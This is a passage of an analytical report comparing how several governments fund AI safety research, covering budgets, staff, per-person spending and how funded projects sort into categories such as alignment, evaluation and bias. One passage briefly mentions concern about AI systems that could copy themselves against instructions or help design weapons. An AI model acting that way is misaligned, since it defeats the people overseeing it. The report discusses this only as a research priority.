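Even the firm figures vary between sources. ADM+S put Australia's A$29.8 million budget at A$29.4 million, and Pearls and Irritations rounded it to A$30 million. These differences are harmless, but comparing the Australian figure with Japan's ¥8.8 billion as if both were annual budgets would be a much bigger error.

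The difference between one-off and recurring money matters most for Japan. Its one-off money puts it far ahead in 2026. Without further supplements, it would drop to fifth, because its largest recurring item for safety in the broad sense is the roughly US$5 million a year for the National Institute of Informatics. Spreading the ¥8.8 billion over five years, like a Canadian or Singaporean budget, would give about US$12 million a year, still less than South Korea's budget line.

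### How the order changes

The next table applies the fourth step. The narrow estimates count about a quarter of Canada's money, half of South Korea's budget line, one of Australia's four teams and three of India's 13 projects, as explained in each country's section. Singapore's figures include an assumed S$2 million a year for its institute's staff. Japan has published no split, so its narrow figure assumes that half of the ¥8.8 billion pays for evaluating advanced AI. The table omits Canada's two pledges that have no timetable.

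| Country | Narrow count, US$ million a year | Broad count, US$ million a year | Population, million | Broad count per person, US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, mostly one-off | 29 | Up to 111 | 123 | 90 |
| South Korea | 9.8 | 19.6 | 52 | 38 |
| Singapore | 2.2–2.5 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 118 |
| Canada | 1.8 | 7.2 | 41 | 18 |
| Australia | 1.2 | 6.3 | 28 | 22 |
| China, foundation calls only | 0.6 | | 1,405 | |
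| India | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,460 | 0.03 |

The countries rank in almost the same order on both counts, but leaving out bias, privacy and deepfakes cuts most countries' totals by at least half, and Australia's and India's by about four-fifths. Japan's narrow figure for 2026 rests on a guess, but Japan probably still ranks first, because South Korea would overtake it only if less than a sixth of the ¥8.8 billion went to evaluating advanced AI.

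Canada's position could change the most. If the government paid LawZero the C$150 million over five years, this one grant would add almost US$22 million a year, nearly all of it in the narrow count. Canada would then rank second to Japan, and probably first once Japan's supplement ran out.

The countries rank very differently by awards than by commitments. Japan and South Korea lead on commitments but have published no amounts for their safety awards, so they can't be ranked here. Canada, the only country that publishes what its projects receive, has awarded about US$3 million. Singapore probably awarded more, because the 13 projects in its broad count could have received up to US$22 million. It would fall behind Canada only if its teams had received less than about 14 per cent of that maximum. India's 13 projects must have cost less than US$2.3 million, the pillar's whole budget, and Australia's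 institute gives no grants.

Singapore provides the most funding per person, because it has only about six million people. Canada and Australia, which have similar budgets, swap places in this ranking. India and China are so populous that even a much larger budget would be tiny per person. Funding per person is a fair way to judge how much of the burden a country carries, but it is a poor guide to what the money can buy, because training a researcher or testing a model doesn't cost less in a small country.

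### Staff as a second measure

Staff numbers show whether an institute can use its budget and how ambitious it is. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the British institute was aiming for 300 people and the American one for 80.

| Institute | Staff | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK (yardstick) | Over 200 | Includes 90 specialists |
| US (yardstick) | About 30 | 2024 information; later counts range from 34 to 60 |
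| Japan | 31 | Includes people with a second post elsewhere |
| South Korea | 6 | Technical evaluators only |

Canada, Singapore, India and Australia are missing because none of them has given a comparable official count.

The A$120 million a year that Dudley-Nicholson reported for the British institute is about US$78 million, or roughly US$390,000 per staff member. Japan's supplement comes to US$1.9 million for each of its 31 staff, almost five times as much. The comparison is rough because much of the Japanese money goes to contractors and some pays for robot research elsewhere. But Japan had about three-quarters of the British institute's annual money and about 15 per cent of its staff, which suggests that money was not Japan's tightest constraint in 2026. South Korea's budget is much smaller, so a lack of money may partly explain its shortage of staff.

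### Whether the sums are negligible

Critics in several of these countries say their governments spend next to nothing on AI safety. In October 2026 the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee accused South Korea's science ministry of pressing only the accelerator on AI, and the ministry said it would announce safety measures in December (Edaily, *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)*, 2026). Kate Chaney made a similar complaint about Australia.

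The claim's premises are that the sums are small compared with what governments spend on AI, that the published safety budgets include most public funding for safety research, and that researchers could make good use of much more money.

The share of government AI funding that goes to safety differs widely between countries. South Korea's safety line is 0.3 per cent of the science ministry's AI budget for 2027. That budget is 57 per cent of the government's AI spending, according to Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government*, so the safety line is less than 0.2 per cent of the total. The ministry also set aside 70 billion won, two and a half times the safety line, to help smaller firms respond to AI threats. India's safety pillar gets 0.2 per cent of its AI mission's budget. Canada's money for expanding its safety work is about 2 per cent of its C$2.3 billion AI strategy (Riehl,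 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*). Japan's AI safety institute got 2 per cent of the AI money in the country's supplementary budget.

South Korea's large purchase of processors showed that such shares are weak evidence of neglect. National AI totals are also hard to compare. A chart in slides by Japan's Cabinet Office puts Indian government investment in AI at US$16 billion between 2019 and 2023, but the whole IndiaAI Mission is worth about US$1.15 billion. The chart is based partly on figures from a commercial website.

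The British institute is a better comparison because it does the same kind of work. Excluding Japan, the six countries' narrow counts total about US$16 million a year, a fifth of the British institute's budget, although the six have about three billion people. Their broad counts total about US$41 million, just over half of that budget. Some of the British budget falls outside the narrow count, so comparing all of it with the narrow counts overstates the gap.

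On these figures, funding for India's pillar and the two Chinese foundation calls is negligible. Japan's funding in 2026 is not, and Canada's would not be if LawZero received its full C$150 million. South Korea, Singapore and Australia each spend a modest amount that could support a few good teams.

### Support that the budgets leave out

Universities pay professors from general funds, so safety grants may be only part of the public money spent on safety research. Canada's AI research chairs are an example. According to The Logic (2026), CIFAR has allocated all C$162.2 million of the programme's money, and there are 143 chairs, an average of C$1.1 million each. Amii noted that Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who won two of the four Canadian alignment grants, both hold such chairs. Their C$165,000 grants may therefore be a small part of what the public pays for their work. If one chair in twenty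 worked mainly on safety, those chairs would account for about C$8 million of safety research, twice what the Canadian safety programme had awarded by March 2026.

The effect could be even larger in China. Adding the rough estimate for China's frontier safety papers, 68 million yuan (almost US$10 million) a year, would raise its narrow count from US$0.6 million to about South Korea's level. Even a third of that amount would put China ahead of Singapore, Canada and Australia.

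Free computing matters in the same way. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada puts recent investment under the Canadian Sovereign Compute Strategy at C$1 billion. If safety researchers got 1 per cent of the computing this buys, their share would be worth C$10 million, the same as the Canadian institute's annual budget.

Shared staff make much less difference. If other agencies paid all 31 people at Japan's institute the ¥15 million each assumed earlier, the uncounted cost would be about ¥465 million, or 5 per cent of the supplement. The planned staff of South Korea's institute would cost about a sixth of the safety budget line, a larger share but not enough to change the country's rank.

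So the second premise is false in Canada and China, and probably elsewhere. The objection still helps these governments less than it seems. The US$78 million also leaves out British universities' block grants and public computers, so counting this support on both sides might not narrow the gap. Salaries and general grants are also weak evidence of government policy, as in China. But critics who leave them out should not present the published budgets as a measure of how much safety research the public pays for.

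### How much more the field could use

In January 2026 the think tank Good Ancestors surveyed 139 AI safety professionals, and 77 per cent recommended a minimum operating budget of A$25 million for Australia's institute, according to the blog Failure First. The institute's average budget is A$7.5 million, less than a third of that. But people usually want more money for their own field, and the survey doesn't show that the institute could spend the money well.

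A government that suddenly multiplied its safety budget would probably fund weak projects, or ordinary AI research relabelled as safety research. Japan's institute had few people to use its large budget, and by March 2026 CIFAR had awarded only 15 per cent of its money to named projects.

Applications to the UK-led Alignment Project suggest a higher limit for grants. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports applications from 466 institutions. The 60 awards averaged £450,000. Funding the other 41 applicants who reached the final stage at the same average would have cost about £18 million (US$25 million), more than the combined narrow count of the six countries other than Japan. The panel presumably had good reasons to reject some of them, but if only half deserved funding, their grants would have cost about US$12 million, three-quarters of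 what those six governments together provide in a year.

The field's limited capacity to absorb money is therefore a better argument against suddenly increasing an institute's staff budget than against giving more grants. Grants also raise that capacity over time by training the kind of people the institutes are struggling to hire.

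## What the money is spent on

Published lists cover 57 projects that Canada, Singapore and India have funded: 24 through CIFAR, 20 through Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and AI Singapore, and 13 through the IndiaAI Mission. Only seven of them, all Canadian, are mainly about alignment or loss of control. There is no comparable list for Japan, South Korea, China or Australia.

### The sorting rule

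Each project goes into one category, in three steps.

1. A project that has little to do with harm from AI systems stays outside the scheme.
2. A project on synthetic content and misinformation, on bias, language and culture, or on privacy goes under that heading, whatever method the team uses.
3. For any other project, the category depends on what the team will produce:
   - a way to make a model pursue the intended goals, or to keep it under people's control (alignment and loss of control);
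   - a test of a model (evaluation and testing);
   - a defence against attacks, accidents or unusual conditions (robustness and security);
   - an account of how a model learns or why it gives an answer (explaining model behaviour);
   - a rule, an institution or evidence about how people respond to AI (governance).

Projects whose titles cover two subjects are classified by the funder's theme. The Canadian shares are based on the amounts that Brooks and Davidson reported, assuming that the eight projects of March 2026 split their money evenly. Singapore's shares are percentages of S$38 million, the most its teams could have received. India has published no amounts.

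| Category | Canada, projects | Canada, share of C$4.1 million | Singapore, projects | Singapore, share of maximum | India, projects | Total projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and loss of control | 7 | 21% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 7 |
| Evaluation and testing | 3 | 9% | 3 | 13% | 2 | 8 |
| Robustness and security | 2 | 5% | 5 | 39% | 0 | 7 |
| Explaining model behaviour | 1 | 4% | 1 | 5% | 1 | 3 |
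| Synthetic content | 3 | 23% | 0 | 0% | 3 | 6 |
| Bias, language and culture | 2 | 20% | 1 | 5% | 4 | 7 |
| Privacy | 1 | 2% | 3 | 11% | 2 | 6 |
| Governance | 5 | 16% | 0 | 0% | 1 | 6 |
| Outside the scheme | 0 | 0% | 7 | 26% | 0 | 7 |

A few large grants account for much of this pattern. CIFAR's two Solution Networks, on forged court evidence and on Nigerian Pidgin, cost C$700,000 each. Without them, alignment would receive about a third of the Canadian money, synthetic content 9 per cent and bias 5 per cent. In Singapore, three projects on the vision systems of self-driving vehicles received most of the robustness money.

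In its first funding round, India's MeitY chose one project for each of eight themes, according to its answer to parliament. The spread of projects across topics therefore reflects the list of themes more than the strength of the proposals.

The counts also depend on how projects that test for a harm are classified. If they were classed by the test instead of the harm, at least four projects would move from bias to evaluation: the Pidgin benchmarks, India's Nishpaksh tool, India's study of gender bias in farming models, and Singapore's work on fairness testing. Evaluation would then account for 26 per cent of the Canadian money and bias for 3 per cent.

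Some alignment projects are also hard to classify. Yoshua Bengio's Catalyst project studies the hidden reasons behind a model's answers, but its goal is a guardrail for AI agents, so it counts as control. A McGill University team is designing interfaces that give software engineers more control over AI coding tools, which fits the category only loosely. A Singaporean project on safeguards for large models and an Indian one on making models forget could also be counted as alignment. The total could reasonably be from five to nine.

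The earlier count of eight Canadian alignment and control projects included all four Alignment Project grants. Under the rule used here, Bei Jiang's work on rare failures counts as evaluation, Yonatan Kahn's work with simulated physics data counts as research on how models learn, and the McGill project is added to alignment and control.

### Work without a project list

In May 2026 Akiko Murakami, the director of Japan's AI Safety Institute, presented eight products from the institute, according to its slides. None is a published test result for a particular model. Three concern evaluation: a guide to what to evaluate, a guide to red-teaming and an open-source testing tool. The other five, which include a map of safety activities and a handbook on data quality, are closer to governance.

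Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives only four example subjects for the 13 projects at Canada's National Research Council. These would fall under synthetic content, robustness, control and evaluation. The Chinese foundation's funding calls list topics but not winners, so the funded projects can't be sorted by category.

### Where priorities and projects diverge

According to *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, a page from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the institute should help governments deal with synthetic content, including impersonation and fraud, and with systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. Synthetic content, alignment and evaluation received 53 per cent of CIFAR's project money. Most of the rest went to bias and governance, which fit the wider list of aims in Davidson's 2025 review.

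That list also includes preventing cyberattacks, which is not the main subject of any of the 24 projects. The government might have left this to its own laboratories. The National Research Council was to handle "direct government priorities like cybersecurity" when the institute launched, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Cybersecurity isn't among the four example subjects either, but nine other projects have no published subject, and some of them may well cover it.

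Singapore's largest mismatch is between the Digital Trust Centre's role as a safety institute and its older purpose, which accounts for the seven projects outside the scheme. The centre's recent research still reflects that older purpose. Its *Our Publications* lists 2026 papers on biometric login and on encryption for finding wireless services. None of the 20 Singaporean projects is clearly about controlling AI systems in use, which is one of the three groups in the later Singapore Consensus.

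India's projects closely match MeitY's themes. They fit less well with the Press Information Bureau's stated goal of home-grown tools that reflect India's "unique socio-technical context", since none of their titles are about caste or Indian languages.

Judging by their titles and descriptions, none of the 57 projects on the three lists mainly tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Governments cited these dangers when they set up safety institutes, and Bengio raised them with Canadian legislators. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* reported that Bengio wanted the law to cover systems that could design weapons or copy themselves against instructions.

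Governments may prefer to run such hazardous tests in-house, as Japan plans to do, in which case award lists would understate the work. But in 2026 Japan's institute was still building its test environment and Australia's was still hiring, so the gap is probably real in some of these countries for now.

### Whether guidelines and benchmarks are research

Sceptics argue that research has to produce new knowledge. Under the OECD's *Frascati Manual*, work counts as research and development only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Most guidelines fail the novelty and uncertainty tests, because their writers collect practices that others have already tried.

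In early 2024 officials compared how Japanese and US guidance define seven elements of trustworthy AI and found the definitions similar. They then spent several months checking how each document uses the terms in context and found no major difference. A company that follows one set of guidance can therefore adapt to the other more easily. This work is useful, but its findings are about the two documents rather than AI systems.

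Writing more benchmark questions to a known recipe or translating an existing test is production work, but designing a test that predicts how a model will behave in real use is research, because nobody knows beforehand whether it will. For example, if a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 random requests will miss the problem about 99 times out of 100. An evaluator would need around three million requests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a million. Jiang's project aims to estimate such rates with far fewer requests.

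Defenders of guidelines reply that findings are of little use if nobody applies them. The Canadian institute's July 2026 guidance on what evaluators should disclose contains no new findings about AI, but it could make other people's results easier to compare and trust. This is a good reason to fund guidance but a weaker reason to call it research, because a government could then meet a research pledge without funding any research.

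New tests and tools should therefore count, but not guidelines. Of the Japanese institute's eight products, only the testing tool clearly qualifies. It runs automatic tests using existing open-source software and adds questions for human reviewers, such as whether the developer keeps proper records of where its data came from. The METI plan that runs to March 2027 includes two items that qualify, a tool for checking AI agents and a new evaluation program, along with a guide that does not.

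### Languages or hard alignment problems

A small funder can support research on subjects that large laboratories neglect, or join the work on the hardest alignment problems. The argument for specialising assumes that the laboratories neglect the subject, that a small grant can make progress on it, and that the funder has some local advantage. The Pidgin network seems to meet all three conditions, because its benchmarks will be the first for the language and its team includes researchers at two Nigerian universities.

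An article on sciencepolicy.ca argues that many countries in the Global South are adopting AI built on Western data without the local expertise to check it, and proposes Canadian support for dialect benchmarks and training. Brooks reported that Blessing Ogbuokiri, who co-directs the Pidgin network, expects the work to also help immigrant and Indigenous communities in Canada who use other varieties of English.

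The weakest premise is that this work is neglected, because Pidgin speakers are a large market and companies may eventually do it for commercial reasons. A benchmark also protects people only if developers run it. The Pidgin team also plans to give its tools to policymakers, who could require companies to use them.

Those who favour funding alignment research argue that the stakes are higher and that everyone benefits from a solution. The Government of Canada (2025) said it joined the Alignment Project to keep advanced systems transparent, predictable and responsive to human oversight. The fund offered grants of up to C$1.8 million, plus computing and access to private investors. Each of the four Canadian grants was less than a tenth of that maximum.

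The value of government funding for alignment research depends more on whether it covers questions that companies neglect than on how much it adds to total spending. If companies spend 100 million a year on alignment, a government that adds 1 million raises the total by only 1 per cent, while the same million might be the first spent on safety tests in a neglected language. But a company that relies on corrective training to fix its models has little incentive to prove that the method is unreliable, and Linglong Kong's grant pays for research on whether it is.

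Hard problems are not always expensive to study. Brooks's descriptions suggest that three of the four Canadian grants mostly need people who are good at mathematics, since Kong and Jiang use statistics and Zhijing Jin uses game theory. A small funder could specialise in this kind of alignment research. A grant of C$165,000 would cover little of the cost of experiments on the largest models.

Canada has promised LawZero up to C$150 million, which would put most of the country's alignment money into one idea, Scientist AI. The full amount would be about 37 times what CIFAR had awarded by March 2026, and would raise alignment's share of the combined total from 21 to 98 per cent. It is also more than three times the US$30 million that The Logic reported as LawZero's initial funding from donors. The small grants are the only hedge if Scientist AI fails, so the promise to LawZero strengthens the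 case for them.

### Whether present harms and advanced-model risks compete

Research on deepfakes and research on alignment compete for money only if the budget is too small to fund both. CIFAR's co-directors evidently thought they had to choose when they put known risks first, and Lowey reported that the programme would not fund research on AI's environmental impact.

The Canadian awards show little sign that other topics crowded out research on alignment and control. By March 2026 CIFAR had given C$0.86 million to alignment and control and C$3.24 million to everything else. Raising the first amount to match the second would have taken another C$2.4 million, about a tenth of the C$23 million that CIFAR had not yet awarded to named projects. Even if the national AI institutes were already using half of that C$23 million, the rest would have covered the increase. LawZero received additional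 money from outside the programme.

Competition is more likely over people and the design of funding calls. For example, CIFAR's second Catalyst round required project leaders to come from the social sciences or humanities, so computer scientists with alignment proposals had to find such a leader to apply. Reviewers' time is also limited, and a researcher who works on court evidence for two years can't use that time to study agents.

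Present harms may also help to win political support for a safety budget that pays for less visible work too, because voters can recognise the victims. The Canadian strategy fits this view. The Government of Canada cites a study that ranked the country 42nd of 47 for trust in AI, and wants to raise business use of AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. But a safety budget meant to encourage adoption is vulnerable if businesses will adopt AI without it. In 2025 Catherine Régis, one of CIFAR's co-directors, told The Canadian Press that governments' shift from safety to adoption worried her. That shift threatens research on bias as much as research on loss of control.

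India's safety pillar is so small that research topics compete directly for funding. MeitY chose only five projects in its second round, so a project on dangerous abilities would very probably have replaced one on deepfakes or bias, unless the government had enlarged the pillar.
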